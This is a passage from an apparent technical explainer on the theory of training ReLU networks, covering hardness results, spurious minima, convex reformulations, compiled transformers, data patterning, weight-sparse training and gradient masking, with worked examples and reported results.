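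The best exact method that Froese and Hertrich cite, by Arora and colleagues, tries every possible choice of which examples activate each hidden unit. Once that choice is fixed, the rest of the problem is easy. With n examples, d inputs and k hidden units, the running time grows roughly as 2ᵏn^(dk). For 100 examples, two inputs and four hidden units, this formula gives about 10¹⁷, and each further unit multiplies the result by 20,000.

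Bertschinger and colleagues show that with a second output, the problem becomes as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation in several unknowns, with whole-number coefficients, has a solution in real numbers. Problems equivalent to this one are the hardest in the class ∃ℝ, and computer scientists widely believe that they are harder than NP-complete problems. Bertschinger and colleagues also show that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only if some of the weights are irrational. A program that stores a finite number of digits cannot represent such weights exactly, although rounded weights may be good enough in practice.

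### Where gradient descent gets stuck

The hardness results apply to every possible method. Gradient descent can also fail by stopping at a poor local minimum, a setting of the weights that no small change improves although a better setting exists elsewhere. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, studied this in networks that have no biases and add up the outputs of their hidden units. They drew the inputs from a normal distribution and took the labels from a target network of the same kind, so a perfect solution always existed. The target network's hidden units had input weight vectors at right angles to one another.

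For each combination of sizes, the table lists the share of 1,000 gradient descent runs, each from a random start, that ended at a poor local minimum.

| Units in the target network | Trained network has the same number | Trained network has one more |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

A computer-assisted proof confirmed that true local minima exist at these end points, so the runs had not merely slowed down. In the three failed runs with six units, five units each nearly matched a different target unit. The sixth pointed largely away from the remaining target unit, and the other five each reproduced a small part of that target unit's output. Turning the sixth unit toward the remaining target would have allowed a perfect fit, but every small step in that direction raised the loss.

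Networks stuck at these minima still fit the labels well. Their average loss was 0.025 with six units and 0.033 with twenty. By a separate calculation, always predicting the average label would give losses of about 1.02 and 3.41, so the stuck networks left only about 2.4% and 1% of the variation in the labels unexplained.

Safran and Shamir found no poor minima in networks of up to 20 units when the trained network had at least two more units than the target. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) proves part of this pattern by showing that adding one or two units turns several families of poor minima into saddle points.

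### Why training usually works anyway

Developers routinely train networks far larger than those in the hardness proofs. One reason they can is that the proofs concern the worst case. The data sets in the proofs encode logic puzzles or systems of equations, which photographs of roads are unlikely to do. Other problems that are hard in the worst case can also be manageable in practice. Bertschinger and colleagues give the example of placing guards so that they can see every part of an art gallery, which is also ∃ℝ-complete but is solved well by purpose-built methods.

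The hard data sets also have more examples than the network has hidden units. If a network has at least as many hidden units as examples, and no two examples have the same input but different labels, an exact fit always exists and simple arithmetic is enough to find one. Large modern networks are often closer to this case than to the tight fits in the proofs.

Finally, developers want good predictions on new inputs, which rarely require the lowest possible training error. Fitting noisy labels exactly can even make those predictions worse. However, Huang is asking for a guarantee about the outcome of any particular run, and none of these points provides one.

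### Building a network from a known function

If the target is a known broken line, its changes of slope give the output weights directly, as in the one-input construction described earlier. The same approach works for a smooth curve if the developer first approximates it by joining points on it with straight pieces. For sin x between 0 and π, pieces of width h leave an error of at most h²/8 at every input. A developer who wants an error below 0.001 therefore knows before computing any weights that 36 equal pieces are enough. Huang's construction makes these pieces with 37 units.

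The resulting network may be larger than necessary. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest network for a known function is NP-hard once there is a second hidden layer, even with only one input.

A developer who has only examples can still use a version of this construction. Take the task from the four-unit network earlier, where the output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs x and y is 1, and 0 otherwise. The weighted sum t = x + 2y gives the four examples the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, so they now lie on a line, with labels 0, 1, 1 and 0. Working from left to right, the developer adds a unit wherever the line needs to bend:

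f = σ(t) − σ(t − 1) − σ(t − 2).

This fits all four examples without any search. But t = 2x + y also gives the four examples different values, so the same formula fits them just as well with that t.

| x, y | Output with t = x + 2y | Output with t = 2x + y |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The method extends to any number of examples and inputs and needs at most one unit per example. It guarantees zero training error, but the outputs on all other inputs depend on an arbitrary choice of weighted sum. For ALVINN, the whole function would depend on a single weighted sum of 960 numbers, and there is no reason to expect such a network to steer well on a new road.

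### Turning training into a convex problem

A convex problem has no poor local minima, because its loss surface is shaped like a bowl, possibly with a flat bottom. Standard programs solve such problems reliably from any starting point. In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen, in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, showed how to turn the training of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with weight decay into a convex problem. The method takes the examples and the strength of the weight penalty as its input, and has four steps:

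1. List every on-off pattern, meaning every set of examples on which a single unit could be active.
2. For each pattern, set aside one unit with a positive output weight and one with a negative output weight. Combine each unit's input weights, bias and output weight into one vector. While the pattern holds, the unit's output on the examples is linear in this vector.
3. Minimise the error plus a penalty proportional to the total length of all the vectors. Linear inequalities keep each unit on its pattern.
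4. Turn each vector that is not zero back into a unit. For instance, divide the vector by the square root of its length to get the input weights and bias, and use that square root, with the appropriate sign, as the output weight.

The penalty in the third step equals ordinary weight decay when each unit is scaled to minimize the weight-decay term. It makes most of the vectors exactly zero, so the method determines which units to keep as well as their weights.

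The points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3) from the earlier section on implicit bias show how this works. A unit's knot divides the points into a left group and a right group, and the unit is active on one of them, which gives eight patterns, including "active nowhere" and "active everywhere". If the penalty includes the biases and is very small, the solution comes close to the exact fit with the smallest penalty, which is the one-bend line 2σ(x − 1.5). The convex problem represents this line as a single vector, (2, −3), with length √13 ≈ 3.61, in the pattern "active at 2 and 3". The fourth step gives an input weight of 1.053, a bias of −1.580 and an output weight of 1.899.

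In the convex problem, the data determine only the outputs at the given points, so the penalty determines what happens between them. The line σ(x − 1.2) + σ(x − 1.8) passes through the same four points, and both of its units are active at 2 and 3. Adding their vectors gives (2, −3) again, which lowers the total length from 3.62 to 3.61 and the height at x = 1.5 from 0.3 to 0. *Convex training of Lipschitz-regularized shallow neural networks* (2026) notes that, under weight decay, merging two units with the same pattern and output sign never makes the objective worse. The paper instead penalizes how steeply the network's output can change, and allows several units to share a pattern.

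If the weight penalty leaves out the biases, the one-bend line and the joined line tie again. The problem is still convex, but which of the tied lines results depends on the solver.

### The number of patterns

For n distinct points on a line, a unit has 2n possible patterns. The number grows quickly as the unit gets more inputs. The table gives the count for 100 points in general position, meaning with no special alignment, based on a standard formula for the number of ways a hyperplane can divide a set of points.

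| Inputs | On-off patterns for 100 points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 9,902 |
| 3 | 323,600 |
| 10 | 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| 99 or more | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

With a fixed number of inputs, the count grows only as a power of the number of examples, so the convex problem is solvable in reasonable time for two or three inputs. Froese and Hertrich explain that this does not contradict their theorem, because their problem limits the number of hidden units, while Pilanci and Ergen's method may need as many units as there are examples and minimises a penalised loss. Without a tight limit on units, the method can include every pattern at once, whereas the older exact method was slow because it had to try every combination of k patterns.

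For ALVINN's 960 inputs, even 100 pictures would allow far too many patterns to list, so practical versions use a random sample. *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026) lists reformulations for image networks and transformers, and notes that such reformulations are exact only over the complete set of patterns. It cites a proof by Kim and Pilanci that solving a relaxed version over a random sample comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible result. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) relies on the stronger claim that, under mild conditions, the sampled problem has the same optimal solution as the original.

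The stronger claim can hold only when the sample includes the patterns needed for the best solution. In the four-point example, a sample without "active at 2 and 3" could not produce the one-bend line at its lowest penalty. It could still produce the joined line, using the patterns "active at 1, 2 and 3" and "active at 3", but with a penalty of 3.65 instead of 3.61. The difference in penalty is trivial here, but the prediction at x = 1.5 changes from 0 to 0.5.

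Restricting the network can make the full list of patterns manageable again. *A Recovery Guarantee for Sparse Neural Networks* (2025) reports that requiring most weights to be zero greatly reduces the number of patterns and allows exact optimisation on large data sets. If, in an extreme case, each unit could use only one of ALVINN's 960 inputs, 100 pictures would allow at most 960 · 200 = 192,000 patterns. However, no unit could then combine pixels, which would be a serious limitation.

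The method also depends on the rescaling property of ReLU, which lets the second step combine a unit's weights into one vector. According to *Towards Provable and Scalable Training of Quantized Neural Networks with Ising Optimization* (2025), the method does not readily extend to smooth activation functions such as tanh. The paper offers another convex formulation that covers more activation functions, but notes that exact training remains intractable because the difficulty moves into one of the constraints.

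### Fitting one layer at a time

Ordinary linear regression has a formula for the best weights, but a hidden layer normally doesn't, because nobody knows what its units should output. In *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*, O'Shea and Rajendran (2025) make up a target for every hidden unit so that they can use a formula there too.

For each example, their method multiplies the layer's inputs by one random matrix and the label by another, keeps only the signs of the results, and adds them to get a target for each unit. Each target therefore contains information about both the input and the label. The method then computes the layer's weights by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on squared weights. After passing the data through the finished layer, it repeats the procedure for the next one.

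The weight of a layer with one input and one unit can be computed by hand. Suppose that both random numbers are 1, and that the examples have inputs 1 and 2 with labels 1 and −1. The targets are 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 − 1 = 0. With a penalty of 1 and no starting guess or repeated adjustment, ridge regression gives the weight (1·2 + 2·0)/(1² + 2² + 1) = 1/3.

O'Shea and Rajendran compared the method with back-propagation and with random features, where the hidden weights stay random and only the last layer is trained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on test data.

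| Task | Forward Projection | Random features | Back-propagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of clothing, ten classes | 86.3 | 84.0 | 88.4 |
| DNA sequences that promote gene activity | 81.8 | 72.2 | 87.4 |
| Heart attacks in electrocardiograms | 86.5 | 83.4 | 94.9 |
| Small colour photographs, ten classes | 48.8 | 40.6 | 54.8 |

On the clothing pictures, Forward Projection fitted a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units in 0.34 seconds, while back-propagation took 22.4 seconds. With very few examples, Forward Projection was also more accurate on two medical imaging tasks. For chest X-rays with ten examples per class, it scored 76.6 on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while back-propagation scored 59.7. O'Shea and Rajendran acknowledge that comparing a formula with gradient descent is not strictly like for like.

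Each hidden target contains the label, so an analyst can read a layer's activity as a rough prediction of the answer. To test this, a doctor marked the relevant stretches of 15 electrocardiograms. The layer readings scored 0.61 at identifying those stretches, where 0.5 is guessing. A standard explanation method applied to a network trained by back-propagation scored 0.59. Both scores are low, so the readings are at best a weak guide to what the network uses.

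The formula gives the best weights for each layer's regression problem. But the targets are random, so a different draw gives a different network. Fitting the hidden targets well also does not guarantee a good final answer, and O'Shea and Rajendran learned how accurate their networks were the usual way, by testing them. The method makes training much faster, but it does not let a developer choose the function the network computes.

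Chen's extremum-increment algorithm, which solves for peaks and troughs, also goes layer by layer but starts from the last layer. If no last-layer weights both satisfy the equations and classify the training examples correctly, it brings in the weights of the layer before, and so on back towards the input.

In the step back to an earlier layer, Chen wrongly leaves out a factor in the slope of each S-shaped unit. This factor differs from unit to unit and depends on the weights being solved for, so solving his equations does not in general produce the peaks and troughs he wants.

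The method would also need enormous networks. Chen estimates that a network with one hidden layer needs more weights than the number of examples times inputs times classes. The clothing data set has 60,000 pictures of 784 pixels in ten classes, so it would need more than about 470 million weights. O'Shea and Rajendran's network for the same data has about 2.8 million. Chen suggests using only a representative of each cluster of similar examples, or using the equations to choose starting weights for back-propagation. He reports no accuracy to compare with the figures for Forward Projection.

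### Compiling a program into weights

A developer who knows the steps of a calculation can turn them into weights directly. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind described in 2023, does this for transformers. It takes a program written in RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what the parts of a transformer can do. The developer also specifies which symbols may appear in the text and its maximum length.

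Tracr determines which values each variable in the program can take and gives each variable its own coordinates in the vectors that pass between layers. It translates steps that gather information from other positions into attention heads, and calculations at a single position into layers of ReLU units. It arranges these parts in the right order and sets their weights without training data or gradient descent.

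A simple program computes the fraction of letters so far that are x. For the text "xaxx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4. The network compiled from this program marks each x with a 1 and every other letter with a 0. An attention head then gives equal weight to the current position and all earlier ones, so its output is the average of these marks. The developer knows what every coordinate means, what the network computes and how it computes it.

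This makes compiled networks useful for testing interpretability tools, since researchers can check a tool's explanation against the program. But a tool that works on them may fail on trained networks, which often spread several concepts over the same units. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled networks more like trained ones by compressing them into fewer dimensions with gradient descent. They could then study superposition in a network whose original program they knew.

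### What the developer has to specify

Compiling a network requires a program, and building one from a known function requires that function. Nobody can write down either for recognising a fish in a photograph. If someone could, an ordinary program would do the job, and the main reason to turn it into a network would be to study the network.

Methods that start from examples avoid this requirement, but they need a criterion for choosing a function, such as a small error plus small weights. Several functions may meet the criterion equally well, or the best one may be one that the developer does not want. Pomerleau could not have listed the right steering for every picture a camera might take. He could have chosen a convex objective for his recorded drives, but the network that best met it could well have steered by the grass, and a solver that always finds the best solution would have returned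 that network every time.

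## Steering training towards a chosen mechanism

Developers can also keep gradient descent and change the conditions under which it runs, for example by adding training data. They usually have to guess what the network will learn from the data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tried to calculate which data to use. They describe patterning as the inverse of interpretability, because a developer starts with the internal structure they want and works out which training data will produce it, rather than starting with a trained network and working out its structure. So far, the method has made a wanted result more likely but has not guaranteed it.

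### From a change in the data to a change in the network

Patterning relies on susceptibilities, a term borrowed from physics. A susceptibility is the rate at which some measured property of a network changes as the training data shift slightly towards particular examples. Suppose a developer measures several properties, μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and can shift the data towards several groups of examples by amounts h₁, h₂ and so on. If χᵢₖ is the susceptibility of property i to group k, small shifts change property i by χᵢ₁dh₁ + χᵢ₂dh₂ + … . For all the properties together, this is the matrix equation

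dμ = χ dh.

The developer knows the change they want, dμ, and needs a shift dh that produces it. There are usually far more examples than properties, so many shifts would work. If no row of χ is a combination of the others, one of them is

dh = χᵀ(χχᵀ)⁻¹dμ,

because multiplying it by χ gives back dμ. It is also the shift with the smallest sum of squares. The matrix in front of dμ is the pseudoinverse of χ, written χ†. The pseudoinverse exists for every matrix, so the general formula is dh = χ†dμ.

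With two properties and two groups of examples, χ might be diag(2, 0.5). The first group then affects only the first property, at a rate of 2, and the second group affects only the second property, at a rate of 0.5. Here χ† is the ordinary inverse, diag(0.5, 2), so moving the first property by 1 takes a shift of 0.5, and moving the second by 1 takes a shift of 2. If the shifts are shares of the training data, a shift of 2 is impossible, and the developer must accept a smaller change in the second property. Properties that respond weakly need the largest shifts, for which a linear formula is least reliable.

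Reweighting the data cannot achieve some targets. For example, it cannot raise one property and lower another if both respond identically to every example. When a target is unachievable, the formula gives the closest achievable shift, which may be zero.

Retraining the network once for each example would be a hopelessly slow way to measure χ. Wang and Murfet avoid this by defining each property as an average over the Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over weight settings in which settings with a lower loss on the data are more probable. They restrict it to the neighbourhood of the trained network. Giving an example x more weight makes settings that do badly on x less probable. If a property φ tends to be high at those settings, its average falls. Up to a constant factor, the susceptibility is therefore

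χₓ = −Cov(φ, ℓₓ − L),

where ℓₓ is the loss on x, L is the average loss, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. For instance, if three equally likely settings give φ the values 1, 2 and 3 and give ℓₓ − L the values 0, 0.3 and 0.6, the covariance is 0.2 and the susceptibility is −0.2. To sample such settings, Wang and Murfet start from the trained weights and run gradient descent with added random noise.

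### Speeding up or preventing an induction circuit

The first experiment used a language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight attention heads each. Such models usually develop an induction circuit, which continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text and the current word is "the", the circuit predicts "cat". A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, and a head in the second layer finds the word marked "the", which is "cat", and copies it.

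For each token in the training text, the researchers measured 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. The property they measured for each head was the average rise in loss when only that head's weights vary. Earlier work had found that the second-strongest pattern in these susceptibilities links repeated phrases in the text to the network's induction circuit, although it accounts for only about 2% of the variation. When the target is to strengthen or weaken only this pattern, the formula reduces to reweighting each token according to its score on the pattern.

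Tokens that scored below −2, mostly continuations of repeated phrases, got a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4 in the training loss. Tokens that scored above 0 kept a weight of 1, and those in between got intermediate weights. The researchers trained four networks for each setting.

With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier than in ordinary training and matched repeated phrases more strongly. Ordinary networks typically had one induction head and sometimes two, while networks trained with a weight of 4 often had three. As a side effect, removing the repeated phrases changed how the heads responded to parts of words, numbers and opening brackets. Loss on ordinary text was also highest when the repeated phrases were removed, and lowest with ordinary training.

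The results agree with the prediction, but a developer might have made the same prediction without susceptibilities, since a network that gets no training on repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to continue them. None of the four settings chose the tokens by a simple rule, such as "any pair of words that has occurred before", so the experiment does not show how much the measurements added. Training the network took the equivalent of about 15 million forward passes (runs of the network on one sample), while measuring the susceptibilities took about 7.7 billion, or roughly 500 times as many. Those measurements covered only enough text for about 4,000 training steps, and the researchers reused it for up to 20,000.

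### Why the posterior favours one perfect fit over another

Wang and Murfet's second experiment was about choosing between two solutions that both fit the training data perfectly. Both have the same training loss, so they measured the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal weight settings around a solution shrinks as less excess loss is allowed. When the allowed excess loss is very small, halving it divides this volume by about 2^λ.

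For a single weight with the loss w², the excess loss stays below ε when w is between −√ε and √ε. Halving ε shortens this interval by a factor of √2, so λ = ½. With the flatter loss w⁴, the factor is 2^(1/4) and λ = ¼. If each of d weights must separately hit an exact value, as w does in the first example, λ = d/2. The three-weight network from the beginning must meet only one condition, v(2w + b) = 1, so its coefficient is ½ instead of 3/2. All five solutions listed for it have this coefficient, so λ would not help anyone choose among them.

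With n examples, the posterior concentrates on settings whose excess loss is at most about 1/n, and the volume of these settings around a solution is roughly proportional to n^(−λ). If solutions A and B fit equally well, the odds of A against B are therefore roughly n^(λ_B − λ_A). With 10,000 examples and a difference of ½ in λ, the solution with the lower λ is favoured by about 100 to 1, ignoring factors that depend on n weakly or not at all.

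Differences in loss affect the odds much more. If A's average loss is lower by 0.01, its odds are multiplied by e¹⁰⁰ over 10,000 examples. But when the losses are equal, a developer can in principle favour A by finding data that raise B's coefficient without changing A's.

### Nesting or counting brackets

The test case came from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, in which Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to recognise correctly nested strings of brackets. Every string in the training data was either correctly nested, such as "(())()", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Strings like "())(", which have equal numbers but are not correctly nested, never appeared. A network could therefore classify all the training data correctly either by checking the nesting or just by counting the opening and closing brackets.

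All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the kinds they had trained on. On 1,000 of the excluded strings, some networks rejected nearly all of them, as the nesting rule requires, and others accepted nearly all of them, as a counting rule would. A small third group classified strings by whether the first bracket was an opening one. Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers could learn either nesting or counting, depending on the seed and settings such as weight decay.

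Wang and Murfet took 30 of these networks and measured how 1,024 training strings affected each network's local learning coefficient. They averaged the results for the three networks that followed the nesting rule most closely and for the three that followed it least. This gives a matrix χ with two rows, χᴺ for nesting and χᴱ for equal counting. To favour nesting, they want to lower the first coefficient and raise the second, so the target is (−ε, ε). If the rows are at right angles and have the same squared length a, then χχᵀ is a times the identity matrix, and the formula becomes

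dh = (ε/a)(χᴱ − χᴺ).

The strings to add are those with the largest gap between their two susceptibilities. To favour counting, the signs are reversed.

The researchers looked at the strings with the most extreme gaps, described what the strings had in common, and generated more like them, rather than applying these weights directly. One kind, called almost nested, is a properly nested string followed by two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Adding these should favour counting. The other kind, called almost equal, has two more brackets of one type than of the other, and closing brackets tend to come before opening ones, as in ")))(". Adding these should favour nesting. Both rules reject both kinds of string, so the labels don't indicate which rule the developer wants.

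The original training set had 100,000 valid and 100,000 invalid strings. For each modified set, the researchers replaced some invalid strings with new ones and trained 100 networks. The score in the table is the average share of excluded strings that the networks rejected. It is 1 for perfect nesting and 0 for perfect counting.

| Training set | New strings | Effect on the local learning coefficient | Average score |
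|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | | 0.310 |
| Almost nested | 18,300, two copies each | rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal | 19,000, four copies each | fell for both, more for nesting | 0.497 |

The almost-nested strings worked as planned, and all 100 networks learned to count. The almost-equal strings moved the networks towards nesting, but they did so by lowering the coefficient for nesting, not by raising the coefficient for counting as Wang and Murfet had intended. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for the linear approximation. They attribute the weaker effect of the almost-equal strings to how common these strings already were in the original data, where about 3,700 in 100,000 random strings are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested.

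If a developer knows which rule they want, it is easier to add some of the excluded strings to the training data with the right labels, so that counting no longer fits the data. Patterning is more useful when the developer can't produce or label such examples. However, it still needed trained networks that followed each rule, and the researchers had identified those by testing networks on the excluded strings.

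The experiment also controlled only the rule, not the steps a network uses to apply it. Li and colleagues found different types of attention heads in networks that followed the nesting rule. Some heads always attended most to the places where the nesting breaks, while for others, whether they did so depended on the last bracket. By disabling heads, the researchers found that some of them worked against the rule. A score of 1 on the excluded strings therefore doesn't identify the mechanism.

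### From the posterior to a training run

The theory behind patterning describes the Bayesian posterior, but gradient descent trains the networks. Wang and Murfet assume that gradient descent tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours, and they call this "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Their experiments support the assumption for these two tasks.

It cannot hold in general, because the result of gradient descent also depends on the starting scale and step size, which do not appear in the posterior. In the earlier V-shaped example, training from small weights ends on a flat line with a loss of 0.09. If a developer repeated the same three points many times, the posterior would strongly favour a perfect fit, but gradient descent on the average loss would follow the same path.

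Susceptibilities are also local, in that they describe the surroundings of one trained network. The developer then trains a new network from scratch, and it may end up somewhere else. For these reasons, patterning is best judged by how it changes the proportion of runs that reach the wanted solution. With the almost-equal strings, many networks still did not learn nesting. With the almost-nested strings, 100 of 100 runs succeeded, but even that is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3% if the runs were independent.

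### Patterning a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model with 9 billion weights. A reward model scores answers so that developers can train a language model to give higher-scoring ones. Reward models learn from pairs of answers in which one was preferred, and they often develop a bias towards long or heavily formatted answers.

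Wang and colleagues measured a model's loss on three parts of a benchmark called RM-Bench. In the easy part, the better answer is longer or more heavily formatted. In the normal part, the styles match, and in the hard part, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. They aimed to raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the other two, so they calculated a weight for each of 74,508 training pairs and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over five seeds, and includes results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark.

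| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Patterned with 3 properties | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Patterned with 15 properties | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With three properties, the gain on the hard part nearly equals the loss on the easy part. This is expected of a model that relies less on style, which was the purpose of the target. But part of the loss was an unwanted side effect. Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on easy questions about requests that sound unsafe but that a model should answer.

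Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a much shorter refusal. Patterning had given these pairs an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs. Resetting them to 1 reduced the fall from 44.1 percentage points to 13.3 and left the gain on the hard part intact. Dividing the benchmark by subject into 15 properties avoided most of the damage but caused a larger loss on RewardBench 2.

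These changes were far too large for the linear theory to be accurate. In the three-property version, 5.3% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers for those. They chose the strength of the intervention by trying several values. In their view, the theory gives only the direction of the change, and its usefulness at this strength is an experimental finding.

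Measuring the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA B200 GPUs, but the same weights raised hard-part accuracy by 16.0 points in a smaller model of the same family and 13.6 points in a larger one, with no new measurements. In a model from a different family, they raised it by only 2.8 points. SteerRM, a rival method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished model and needs no training, has raised hard-part accuracy by up to 13.2 points.

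This study's target was a set of benchmark losses, so it specified behaviour. The researchers expected a change in behaviour to come with a change in how the model computes its scores, but they did not identify the mechanism before or after.

### Training with most weights at zero

Weight-sparse training, the method Moon highlighted for its readable circuits, restricts the weights a network can use without changing the data. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They gradually reduced the number of nonzero weights, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks.

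The circuits for these tasks had roughly one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One circuit uses only nine connections to determine whether quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An early unit is active on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the position where the quotation must close.

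A circuit that people can read may still use a flawed method. To decide whether a list in code should end with one closing bracket or two, one model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. A nested list with two opening brackets in 40 tokens averages 0.05, while a flat list with one in 10 averages 0.1, so a long nested list can score lower than a short flat one. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long nested lists, and that an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment would make it end a flat list with two brackets. Long lists also misled ordinary models of similar ability.

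Sparse training favours mechanisms with few connections, but gradient descent still determines which one forms, so nobody chose the averaging method. Sparsity does let a developer find the fault by reading the circuit. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be understood individually, far more than in ordinary models.

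Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce leading models. To partly get around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with linear maps to translate between the two models' internal activity. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the quotation with the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

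### Choosing where a network stores knowledge

Selective gradient masking gives a developer direct control over one aspect of a network's structure, the place where it stores a chosen kind of knowledge. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed it so that developers could remove dangerous knowledge after training. They reserve some hidden units and attention heads in every layer for the chosen subject and divide the training data into three groups:

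- Text labelled as belonging to the subject updates only the reserved weights, because the method sets all other gradients to zero.
- Text labelled as unrelated trains the network with the reserved weights switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
- Unlabelled text trains the whole network normally.

After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. Shilov and colleagues tried this with biology, in a language model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. The resulting model did worse on biology than models trained without the biology articles that had the same level of general knowledge. Reaching a given level of general knowledge took about 6% more computation than ordinary training. The removal was also hard to undo. Restoring the model's original performance on biology took 92 million tokens of retraining, compared with 13 million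 after using a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model.

The method tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, Spanish text that was mistakenly left unlabelled still mainly updated the reserved weights, probably because those weights were already handling Spanish.

*Memorization Sinks* (2025), however, used a similar form of gradient masking to isolate memorised text and found that it made the network worse in general, even before anything was removed. In that version, each piece of text updated only one of two sets of hidden units, and the paper concludes that some units need to learn from all the text. The unlabelled text in Shilov and colleagues' method may meet this need. Developers also have to plan the separation in advance because, as *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) points out, masking stops new text on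 the subject from changing the original weights but does not remove what they have already learned.

### Training a network to match a program

Gradient masking controls where a network stores knowledge, but not how the network uses it. Interchange intervention training adds a loss that penalizes the network for departing from a chosen mechanism. Suppose the mechanism adds three numbers by first computing s = x + y and then s + z. On the inputs 1, 2, 3, s is 3, and on the inputs 4, 5, 6, it is 9. Replacing the first s with the second should change the first answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The developer chooses a part of the network to represent s, makes the same swap there during training, and counts any answer other than 12 as an error.

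*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses a strict form of this training to produce transformers with two to six layers that all implement the same program. The program comes from a network compiled with Tracr. Of the methods that still use gradient descent, this one comes closest to Huang's aim of reaching a solution specified in advance, although the developer still has to check after training how well the network matches the program. Like compiling, it only works if someone can write the program first.

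## Whether the simplest networks explain larger ones

Most of the exact results so far concern networks with one hidden layer, often with only one or two inputs. Huang chose this case deliberately. In *On the Principles of ReLU Networks with One Hidden Layer*, he writes that the natural way to study a system in science is to investigate its smallest component, and that understanding shallow networks may be the foundation for understanding deeper ones. His July 2026 paper extends the theory to several hidden layers, which provides a way to check this argument. Most of the one-layer principles survive in a modified form, but the exact test for which functions a network can compute does not. The paper also relies on the flawed grid theorem of 2024.

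### The argument for starting small

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) make a fuller case for simple settings in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Physicists learned a great deal about systems they could not solve by studying ones they could solve exactly, such as the hydrogen atom. Some neural networks can also be solved exactly. One example is the deep linear network, which has multiple layers but no activation functions, so it can compute only linear functions. The weights of its layers still multiply one another, and its training still goes through plateaus and sudden changes. The earlier example with two features, where each strength was the product of two weights, is a small network of this kind. It learned the stronger feature first, and Simon and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary networks likewise learned simpler functions before more complex ones.

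They also note that a complete theory of deep learning would have to cover the simplified cases. Small networks can therefore refute a general explanation. If a principle is supposed to hold for all networks but fails with one hidden layer, there is no need to test it with a hundred. For example, Chen's claim that networks handle new examples by moving peaks and troughs onto the data failed on a network with two hidden units.

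Success on a small network proves much less than failure does, and a theory of large networks need not hold for small ones. The ideal gas law, for example, describes the air in a room well but not a box of three molecules. Simon and colleagues expect their theory to break down in many small or hand-built cases, and they consider it "all but hopeless" to track individual weights in practical systems. They prefer to describe averages over many units, and one of their main simplifications is to make the network infinitely wide. Huang cites their paper with approval but simplifies in the opposite direction, towards networks small enough to follow unit by unit.

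### Boundaries that bend

The central concept in *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* is the path, meaning the units that are active for a given input and the connections between them. Inputs with the same path form a region, and the network is linear within each region.

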